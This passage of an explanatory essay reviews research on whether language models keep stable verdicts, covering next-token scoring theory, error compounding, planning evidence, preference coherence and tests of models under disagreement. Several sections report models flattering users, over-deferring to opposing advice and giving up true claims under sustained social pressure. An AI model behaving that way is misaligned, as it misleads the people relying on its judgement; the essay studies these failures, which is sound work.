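For the token that ends the answer, q equals r because nothing follows. This recursion is known in reinforcement learning as a soft Bellman equation. It counts every continuation and gives better ones exponentially more weight, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation uses only the value of the best one.

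Suppose that every answer consists of two tokens, each either A or B, and that a judge scores only finished answers.

| Answer | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.53 |
| AB | 0 | 0.07 |
| BA | 1 | 0.20 |
| BB | 1 | 0.20 |

The value after A is log(e² + e⁰), about 2.13, and the value after B is log(e¹ + e¹), about 1.69. The first token earns no immediate reward, so these values are the logits for A and B, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.61. A model that counted only immediate rewards would pick A half the time. After A, the model writes a second A with probability 0.88, so the probability of writing A twice is 0.61 × 0.88, the 0.53 in the table.

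Because V counts every continuation, the best answer doesn't always determine the first token. If ten tokens could follow B, each making an answer that scored 1, the value after B would rise to 3.30. The model would then start with B 76% of the time, even though the best single answer starts with A. Similarly, a verdict on the cover letters could become more likely because it has many acceptable defences, even if none is very good.

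Blondel and colleagues also connect this to post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. With equal weight on the two, the ideal result is

p(answer) ∝ p(answer before training) × exp(R(answer))

If the model produced the first letter 30% of the time before training, and the reward model scores that verdict 2 and the opposite verdict 0, the ideal trained model produces it 76% of the time. The trained model's score for an answer therefore adds the reward model's score to a measure of how likely the answer was under the original model. If the reward model scores flattery highly, the trained model's score for flattering answers rises too.

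### Why having such a score is not the same as having a view

The equivalence holds for unrestricted functions, which amount to a table with an entry for every possible context. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, so nobody could fill in the table by working backwards from the end. Training on examples avoids that calculation, because a perfect next-token predictor's scores would already contain the right values. A real network can only approximate them, and it has to estimate the value of all possible continuations from the text so far, which Blondel and colleagues acknowledge is hard.

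The paper also limits how much imperfect scores can matter. If no token's score is off by more than ε and answers have at most T tokens, the gap between the two distributions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at most 2Tε. For 100 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 2, which would let the probabilities of typical answers differ by a factor of about seven. The real gap may be much smaller. In experiments with artificial languages small enough for a computer to do the full sum, the two kinds of model reached the same loss.

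A more basic limit is that any distribution over answers has a matching score, even that of a program that writes random words, because R can always be the logarithm of the answer's probability.

The equation doesn't even show that a model looks ahead. In the example, all the reward came at the end, so the first token's score had to reflect that later reward. If each token instead receives a reward equal to the logarithm of its own probability, A gets −0.50 immediately and B gets −0.93, V is zero everywhere, and all four answers keep their old probabilities. The same model therefore also fits a description with no lookahead. Millière and Buckner's warning about redescription applies in the other direction too, because describing a network as a scorer of whole answers does not give it a capacity for judgement.

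The proof shows that a model's scores can reflect the whole answer even though it scores one token at a time. But the scores do not have to express the model's own view. A model writing a glowing reference for a lazy employee gives high scores to praise because praise belongs in that document. A formula computed from the output probabilities therefore cannot show that the network contains an evaluative position.

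### Whether small errors ruin a long answer

The bound above grows with the length of the answer, and the best-known argument against language models starts from a similar worry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made it for years. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) declared that autoregressive language models "are doomed". He lets e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

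P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the per-token error rate e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that half of all answers contain an error by about 70 tokens at that rate, and by about 700 tokens at 0.1%.

The algebra is right, but it depends on three assumptions that Miranda sets out: every token has the same chance of error, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) writes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

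The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose instead that an answer on track goes wrong with probability 1% at each token, and an answer off track gets repaired with probability 10%. In the long run the share of answers on track is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91

It is 0.94 after 10 tokens, 0.91 after 100, and still 0.91 after 10,000. The repair rate is invented for illustration, but with any steady repair rate above zero, the value levels off above zero.

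The chance of writing 100 tokens without an error is still 0.37. LeCun's formula therefore holds for tasks in which one wrong character ruins the result and can't be corrected. But a reply is still good if it credits the invoicing result to the wrong letter and corrects the mistake in the next sentence.

If e counts every slip, the formula does not apply, because many slips can be repaired. If e counts only slips that no continuation could repair, errors are permanent by definition, but nobody has shown that such slips happen at a steady 1% per token. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument. It measures the distance between the model's output and a reference output in a way that further text can never reduce, so errors are permanent because of the measure it uses.

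Even with permanent errors, "doomed" would require that accuracy stop improving. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, with p as the accuracy of each step:

length = log(success rate) / log(p)

If a model has the same accuracy at every step and never corrects a mistake, raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the length of task it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. Experiments in the same work showed that real models' accuracy varies and that they may correct their mistakes.

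A model's error rate can also rise as its output gets longer. *LongProc* (2025) tested models on long step-by-step outputs and used their results at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict their performance at greater lengths, assuming a constant error rate. In most cases the models did worse than predicted, which suggests that errors became more frequent as the output grew. Those models, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that more context always makes a model more reliable.

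Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, arguing that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the others become easier to predict as text accumulates. If they are right, an answer's reliability depends on a few decisions, such as the word that names the better letter. The idea is plausible, but they assembled it from other researchers' findings and have not fitted their formula to data.

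This applies to a model's stance only by analogy. Correctness has a standard outside the model, whereas a stance can drift only relative to the model's own earlier verdict, and leaving that verdict for a good reason is not an error. "Repair" is also ambiguous here. Suppose the network scores "first" higher, but the random draw produces "second". The assistant might then correct the word or defend it. Either would make the text coherent again, but only the correction would preserve the position. Models do sometimes backtrack, but the formula can't predict when.

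### What training on the next token can fail to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, think the argument about compounding errors overlooks a worse problem, which is that training may not produce a good predictor. If a good predictor made mistakes only while writing, software that checked each step and backtracked could correct the answer. Such software won't help much if the model never learned which step to take.

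They demonstrate this with a puzzle in which several arms lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the links in random order, along with the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them. Suppose the links are 3→9, 7→5, 5→2 and 7→3, the start is 7 and the goal is 2. The answer is 7, 5, 2. To write the 5, the network has to trace the path back from 2, looking up one link at a time. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that a longer arm needs a longer chain of these lookups to produce one token.

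Once the 5 is written, though, the network can find the 2 by looking up the one link that starts at 5. Teacher-forced training always supplies the correct 5, so the network soon learns this shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. After that, only the first step could still teach the network to look ahead, and a single right-or-wrong token gives it very little help in finding the whole chain of lookups.

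The experimenters trained two transformers and a Mamba model on 200,000 such graphs, until the models fitted the training answers perfectly. On new graphs with the same shape but different labels, the models found the right path about one time in d, where d is the number of arms, which is no better than guessing. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure occurs even with two arms.

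The models did far better when they had to write the path backwards, because every step was then a simple lookup. Replacing the revealed answer with dummy tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, since it removed the shortcut.

A similar problem could arise with the cover letters. Reviewers often give their verdict before their reasons. In pretraining, the network predicts those reasons after seeing the verdict, so it could learn to justify any verdict without learning how to reach one. It would then pick a letter more or less at random and defend the choice fluently. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture something similar about stories. A novelist has to devise the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but a teacher-forced model might write arbitrary conflicts and then force a resolution.

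Neither extension follows from the puzzle, because ordinary text contains many more hints than a list of links. For instance, some reviewers give their reasons before their verdict, and a weak letter usually has more than one weak sentence.

Blondel and colleagues reply that a network which truly minimised the next-token loss would get the first step right. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of reaching that minimum, not to the objective. This is compatible with the experiments, in which the trained models memorised the first steps for 200,000 graphs without finding the rule that works on all of them. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) likewise accepts that a standard transformer can represent the solution, but leaves open whether teacher forcing can teach it.

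Later work found several ways around the failure:

- *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary teacher forcing but added a later point on the path to the training text as a subgoal, which let models solve longer puzzles.
- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) also trained the model to predict the order in which upcoming tokens would appear. This model solved every test puzzle with five arms of length five, on which ordinary training did poorly.
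- *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the failure when the graph was in the prompt, but got good results when models had learned one fixed graph during training.
- Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, trained latent-reasoning models to predict several coming tokens internally before writing the next one. These models beat ordinary ones at mazes and Sudoku.

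The amount of training data also affects results. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), some methods that train a model to predict several steps ahead did better in earlier tests because they saw new graphs in every batch instead of a fixed set of 200,000.

The failure is real but specific to a particular way of training on a particular kind of problem. Chat assistants are also trained with reinforcement learning, where a bad opening they wrote themselves can lower their reward. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that this may put more pressure on a model to plan.

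### Signs of planning inside trained models

LeCun also claims on his slides that language models "can't plan their answer". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a counterexample from poetry in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They decomposed the model's internal activity into features, components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

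Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model more likely to end the line with "habit". It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, removing the comparison with an animal. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also analyzes a simplified copy of the model, so the interventions are stronger evidence because they changed what the real model wrote.

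Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model plans only if it has an internal representation that both causes it to produce a later word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to that word so that it fits (backward planning). They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" is coming. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, and switching off its features for "accountant" made it less likely to do so. Boosting the equivalent features also helped medium-sized models where they had failed.

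Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Steering the larger Qwen models towards a new rhyme often changed the final word, but the rewritten line didn't lead to that rhyme any better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward but do little backward planning over a whole line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *What's the Plan?*. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To look for backward planning, they removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. For example, they checked whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would write "trick". All the models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. When they had steered a line towards a new rhyme, the models recovered the new rhyme about as often.

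Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it generated the last word, so the steering could produce the rhyme regardless of the line's earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the line itself, so their test shows more cleanly whether those words prepare for the ending.

Finding information about a later word inside a model does not show that the model is planning, because the model may not use that information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to read the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break, and the probes worked well on the largest model in each of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced that vector with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the model switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost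 no effect, because those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead of from the line break.

A model could complete a rhyme by looking back at earlier text when the rhyme is due, without choosing the ending in advance. Similarly, it could keep a stable position by retrieving a stored verdict. Ma and Rui also tested their probes on ordinary text, where the probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency. The models seem to plan only when the task calls for it.

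LeCun could fairly say that rhymes are not what he means by planning. He wants systems that predict how the world will change after an action, and he still sees language models as essentially a dead end, as Brown University (2026) reports. But a reply about cover letters requires an early sentence to depend on a conclusion the assistant hasn't yet written, not a model of the physical world.

The nearest evidence for that comes from another experiment by Maar and colleagues, on questions with one-word answers. They steered models at the end of the question, for example from "eye" towards "heart", and all 23 models tended to switch from "an" to "a" before naming the new answer. An equivalent test for the cover letters would use a reply that describes both letters before it picks one. Experimenters could replace the vectors at the end of the user's question with those from a conversation in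 which the letters had changed places, then see whether the descriptions became more or less favourable before the verdict. The planning found so far covers a single word or a line of verse, which is much shorter than such a reply.

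## Measuring whether stated positions stay stable

A tester who cannot look inside the network can learn a good deal by asking about the two cover letters repeatedly. The tester usually repeats the question, rewords it, swaps the order of the letters, asks for a longer answer, makes one letter better or worse, and finally disagrees with the verdict without giving a reason. A stable position should shift only when one of the letters is made better or worse.

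### How often an unchanged preference disagrees with itself

Suppose the assistant names the first letter with probability 0.8 whenever someone asks. Two of its answers agree if both name the first letter or both name the second, so the rate of agreement is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

If a model gives one verdict with a fixed probability of 0.8, almost a third of repeated pairs will disagree even though its preference hasn't changed. Getting different verdicts from a single run of each of two wordings is therefore weak evidence that the wording matters. A tester needs many runs of each wording to compare them. Even ten runs aren't many, since an estimate of 0.8 from ten runs has a standard error of about 0.13, and an apparent drop to 0.6 could easily be chance.

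In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji for a tweet, five times per tweet at a temperature of 0.2. For over half of the tweets, the five answers did not all match, which they call "swing". But a model that picks one emoji 87% of the time gives five matching answers only about half the time, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. With two candidate emojis, a temperature of 0.2 produces that 87% from a preference of only 59% at a temperature of 1. Weak but steady preferences would therefore be expected to produce this result. The task also has a recorded right answer, so it is a better test of guessing than of values.

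Perfect repetition can mislead too, since an assistant that always picks whichever letter comes first also agrees with itself until the tester swaps them. To separate the influence of the letter from that of its position, let a be the probability of choosing the invoicing letter when it comes first, and b the probability of choosing it when it comes second:

preference for the letter = (a + b) / 2

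order effect = a − b

The assistant that always picks the first option has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a preference of 0.5 and the largest possible order effect. An assistant with a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 picks the invoicing letter 80% of the time and leans only slightly towards the first option.

### Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

It takes many comparisons to show whether a model's preferences fit together. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they also swapped the order of the options.

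They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. Their method, a Thurstonian model, treats each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the same comparison can come out differently on different occasions. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The software looks for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

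For example, suppose the two variances always add up to 1. If the assistant prefers the first cover letter to the second 80% of the time, their utilities must be 0.84 apart. If it also prefers the second letter to a third 80% of the time, the first letter's utility should be 1.68 above the third's, and the assistant should prefer the first on about 95% of runs. The tester can check this by asking about that pair. If the assistant usually prefers the third letter instead, its choices form a cycle, and no set of utilities can represent them.

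For an entity that answers by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better as models became more capable. (Small probes could read similar utilities from the models' internal activations.)

The ranking stayed stable under changes that should not affect it. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings of the question, different option labels, and prompts with typing errors or odd punctuation. Placing the questions after long software engineering logs hardly changed the utilities. Average utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99.

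Order effects remained when a model had no strong preference. In such cases, GPT-4o usually picked "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked "B". For instance, when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference in a format that does not allow "I don't mind". A small bias towards one label would produce the same pattern, because it would change the answer only when the options are nearly equal. Either way, GPT-4o's preference depends on the amount of money, so the model is not simply following a rule of always answering "A".

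These results are good evidence against the view that stated preferences are random, but weaker evidence that close decisions are stable. A list that includes both asteroid strikes and kayaks contains many easy comparisons, which can keep a correlation high even if verdicts on similar options keep flipping. Before fitting, averaging over orders also removes instability caused by the order of the options, but someone who uses an assistant to choose between two decent cover letters gets one answer to one wording, in one order.

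Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities matched the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is well short of perfect agreement, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, and an open question leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two options.

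### Asking for a longer answer

Most people who want advice about a cover letter expect a longer answer than "A" or "B". In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether short and long answers express the same values. They used five families of small open models, with a base and a post-trained version of each.

For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one of them, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosure is linked to values such as honesty and courage, and silence to privacy and independence. Nair and Wang calculated the weight of each value with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. The values behind each action form a team, and the team behind the chosen action wins. If courage is often on the winning team, its rating rises.

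For the long answers, the models had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values they prioritized most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument, and each value's average position determined its weight.

The two sets of weights correlated weakly. The rankings from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to the ranking from 5. Answers about everyday dilemmas were more consistent than answers about public issues such as crime and automation.

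Some of this inconsistency may come from the measurements. Choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and a writer may open with the most relevant argument instead of the most valued one. Noise lowers the correlation further. If measures of the same thing have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ (how well each correlates with a repeat of itself), the highest correlation one can expect between them is

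√(r₁ × r₂)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they would correlate at only about 0.49 even if the underlying values were identical. Nair and Wang measured how well long answers agree with each other, using ten samples at a temperature of 0.9. Most models ordered their values with statistically significant consistency, but OLMo-7B did not, and its short and long answers were also weakly correlated.

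So their results are a reason not to use a multiple-choice test to predict which values an essay will emphasise. They do not show that a model recommends one action in a word and the opposite action in an essay. A tester could check whether this happens with the cover letters by asking for a one-word verdict in some conversations and a full review in others, then comparing how often each letter wins in each format.

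### Making one option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, if the assistant prefers a letter that reports a one-third cut in invoicing errors, it should still prefer that letter if the reported cut is one-half.

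They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human validators picked out those that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps. The experimenters then compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, with half the trials in each order. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gave a curve of seven win rates:

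p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A curve passed the main test if it never fell. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures were not caused by misreading the ladders.

The test is strict because a single dip makes a curve fail. If each of the six steps had an independent 5% chance of a dip, only 74% of curves would pass. By the same calculation, the average pass rate of 59.5% corresponds to about 92% of steps being free of dips. A smooth rising curve also fitted the average set of win rates well, with an R² of 0.93. The models' preferences therefore mostly respond to quality but contain many local reversals.

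The test is also too lenient in that it allows equal win rates, so a flat curve passes. An assistant that always picks the first option would produce a 50% win rate at every step and get a perfect score. Ajayi and colleagues report that the curves of Opus 4.6, which got the highest score, were notably flat. A separate test found a reliable upward trend in only 58% of Opus 4.6's curves with reasoning on, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4-Nano with reasoning off, which had one of the lowest scores on the main test. A high score can therefore come from either well-ordered preferences or indifference to the size of the change.

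Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues did not find this pattern within the GPT-5.4 family, where the middle-sized model did best. Turning on written reasoning usually made more difference:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
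| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The gains were large for the GPT-5.4 models and small for Nemotron and Opus, and GLM did worse with reasoning on. So reasoning does not always make preferences more coherent.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that models were more coherent about life and species than about religion or personal freedom. They suggest that training text contains more real disagreement about religion and personal freedom, and that models reproduce it. This is plausible, but the final set had four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and only one on religion, so the whole result on religion could be due to one badly made ladder.

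### Pressure from the situation

A prompt can put pressure on a model's position before anyone disagrees with it. Zhang and colleagues asked 106 models about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, using about 150,000 queries per model. They set some questions in imagined situations that varied economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy over five levels of stress.

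Social norms had a significant effect on eight of the ten values, and hierarchy on six. Answers about power, stimulation and pleasure shifted most, while those about benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) hardly changed. With written reasoning, the shifts were 12% smaller overall, though situations involving risk had a larger effect than they did without it.

These shifts may be reasonable responses to the prompts, which described a person in a situation. Someone who has just lost their income may well have reason to care more about security, so a model should not give the same answers for every character. To test whether a model abandons its own position, a tester has to keep the question fixed and add pressure that has no bearing on the answer.

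### When an answer ought to change

Disagreement is a harder case, because another person's opinion can be evidence. Suppose the assistant is 80% confident that the first letter is better, and the user, who disagrees, is right about such things 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the assistant should have afterwards:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

It should be slightly less sure but keep its verdict. More generally, with two options, an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

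Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this ideal in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B and asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city.

1. The model answered, and the experimenters calculated its confidence from the logits of the two options.
2. They asked again in a new prompt, which either showed the model's earlier answer or replaced it with "xx".
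3. The prompt also described advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed, disagreed, or was blanked out. The other model did not exist, so the experimenters could set its advice freely.
4. The model gave a final answer, and they calculated its confidence again.

The condition with a hidden answer and blanked-out advice is the baseline because it gives the model no reason to change its answer. The reported averages imply that the model still changed its answer about 12% of the time, because of random sampling and the slightly different prompt. Disagreement has to produce a higher rate of changed answers than that to show an effect.

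Disagreement had a far larger effect. When the model could not see its earlier answer, it switched in 85% of cases. Many of those switches were justified, since some of the advice supposedly came from a highly accurate adviser. But the model also switched when it should have stayed:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below this confidence | Gemma usually switched below this confidence |
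|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually gave up answers in which it had up to 77% confidence, even when told in the prompt that the adviser was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a two-way question. Across all adviser accuracies, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is not simple sycophancy, which usually means giving too much weight to both agreement and disagreement.

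When the prompt showed the model its earlier answer, the model switched in only 39% of cases after opposing advice, and never after supporting or blanked-out advice. Seeing the answer raised its confidence, although the answer contained no new information. In an ordinary chat the earlier answer is always visible, so this extra confidence partly offsets the model's overreaction to opposing advice. After opposing advice, the model was far less confident than the ideal when its answer was hidden, and slightly more confident than the ideal when it was visible.

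The experimenters tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its earlier answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so its answers still depended on the question. The effect of a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

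Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. People show a similar bias. In an experiment that Kumaran and colleagues cite, participants first judged which way a field of dots was moving, and their later estimates of the exact direction leaned towards that judgement.

These results suggest that once an assistant has praised the first letter, the written verdict itself adds some stability. This is only partly reassuring, because the extra confidence comes from having given a verdict rather than from reading the letters better. The results also concern facts and advice from another model, so they may not carry over to a value judgement and an unhappy user.

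A fairer test of the cover letters would compare several replies to the same verdict:

- The user asks the assistant to confirm its answer, without giving an opinion.
- The user says "I don't agree" or "I agree".
- The user gives an irrelevant reason, such as that the second letter took longer to write.
- The user gives a relevant reason, such as that the advert asks for a warm, personal tone.

A stable assistant would change its verdict about as often after "I don't agree" as after the neutral request, or slightly more if the user is likely to know something. The irrelevant reason should not increase that rate. The relevant reason should have a clear effect, and a larger one when the assistant was unsure at first. An assistant that never changes its verdict would also fail this test, because it ignores good reasons.

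### Five facts under sustained argument

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, applied much heavier pressure. They chose five claims that hardly anyone disputes: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They argue that a core belief supports many others, so a person normally keeps it even after losing an argument about it.

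The experimenters opened each conversation with the corresponding falsehood, which the model rejected. They then followed a branching script of up to 20 turns, in which they appealed to friendship and trust, raised general doubts about whether a trained system can know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. They never offered specific evidence against the claim.

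A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement about the truth. Admitting uncertainty while still affirming the fact did not count, and neither did answering within an openly hypothetical scenario. Each model had five fresh conversations per claim at a temperature of zero, and giving way in any one was enough to count.

The experimenters first tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Social pressure was enough to make all of them give way on all five claims, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these resisted the social pressure, pointed out the contradictions in the user's argument, and held their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation. The experimenters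 still got each of them to give way, mostly by moving from general doubts about knowledge to doubt about the particular claim.

The finding that every model gave way does not show that models gave way often. Sokol and colleagues were looking for any failure and did not report how often each outcome occurred. A model with an independent 5% chance of giving way at each turn would do so at least once in 64% of 20-turn conversations. Real turns are not independent, but the example shows how a long search can find failures in a model that is steady most of the time. They also describe the stopping rule in two ways, once as stopping when the model gave way and once as continuing for all 20 turns, so it is hard to tell how often models returned to the truth afterwards.

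Suspending judgement is also different from endorsing a falsehood. A model that says it can't be certain of anything may be making a respectable concession to general scepticism. But that scepticism applies equally to Madrid and Barcelona, so it doesn't support the claim that Barcelona is the capital. People can lose an argument with a sceptic and still act on their ordinary beliefs. Moving from "I cannot prove it" to "it is false" is a clear capitulation, and a more serious one than moving to "I suspend judgement".

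Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these five claims did not have reliable protection under these conditions. They give several reasons for not concluding that the models lack core beliefs:

- They picked the claims because other knowledge seems to depend on them, but did not check whether this is so inside each model.
- A model's words may change because it is going along with the user, while whatever represents the fact internally stays the same.
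- Other claims might have more protection.
- They did not give the same conversations to people, some of whom might also say what the experimenter wanted to hear.

They left out moral, political and aesthetic claims, which they note may behave differently. Earlier work gives some reason to expect less stability there. According to their summary, Moore and colleagues found in 2024 that models answered reworded questions fairly consistently on simple topics but less consistently on controversial ones. A verdict on two cover letters is neither a settled fact nor a public controversy, so neither result gives a good estimate of how long such a verdict would last under pressure.

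### What a fair comparison with people would need

The ideal scores in these studies come from theory. A coherent person should prefer the better outcome at every step of the ladders, but Ajayi and colleagues did not measure how often real people do. Since a whole curve counts as failed after a single slip, people might also score well below 100%.

Zhang and colleagues compared models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less over repeated queries than people in any of the compared countries varied from one another. This shows that these models give a narrower range of answers than a population does, but not that they are steadier than a person, because each country's figure describes many people and each model's figure describes one system. To compare a model's steadiness with a person's,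 researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, preferably far enough apart for them to forget their answers.

### Whether the architecture or the training causes the instability

Turning on reasoning more than doubled GPT-5.4-Nano's score on the ladder test, although the model kept its architecture and presumably its weights. If the transformer architecture made stable positions impossible, a change that left it alone should not have made much difference to stability. The model's preferences were very uneven without reasoning, but the architecture did not fix them at that level.

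Comparisons between base and post-trained models isolate the effect of training more directly. Nair and Wang found that post-training modestly improved agreement between short and long answers, but did not reliably improve agreement between long answers of different lengths. Mistral-7B, which was post-trained only with instruction fine-tuning, remained inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning made answers to value questions cluster more tightly. It moved those answers in different directions in different model families, so post-training can make a position more repeatable without improving it.

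Scoring differences probably explain part of the gap between the base and post-trained versions of GLM-4.5 on the ladder test. The base version scored 10.1%, against 79.5% for the post-trained version with reasoning off, but Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from its token probabilities and the other models from their answers. Probabilities can show a dip too small to change the chosen answer, and a single dip fails the curve. The base model's win rates fitted a rising curve slightly better than those of the post-trained version.

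Training may also cause models to give way under pressure. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have taught models to defer, which would explain why they give opposing advice too much weight, but they did not test this. Training models not to defer may explain why newer ones are more resistant. Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI reports training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and that Anthropic describes training data for Claude Opus 4.7 in which the model faces pushback from users. However, Opus 4.7 is newer than the models they tested, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of the change between October and February came from such training rather than larger models, different data or new system prompts.

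The transformer architecture could still limit stability, since every model in these tests fell short of full stability on something. Finding such a limit would require comparing transformers with a different design, such as a fully recurrent network, using the same training data and post-training. A simpler experiment would start with copies of one base model. One copy would be rewarded for pleasing the user, another would be rewarded for keeping a verdict unless the user gives a relevant reason, and a third would get no preference training. If the copies differed greatly in how often they abandoned the first cover letter after "I don't agree", the training would be responsible for the difference.

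## Looking for the position inside the model and asking whose it is

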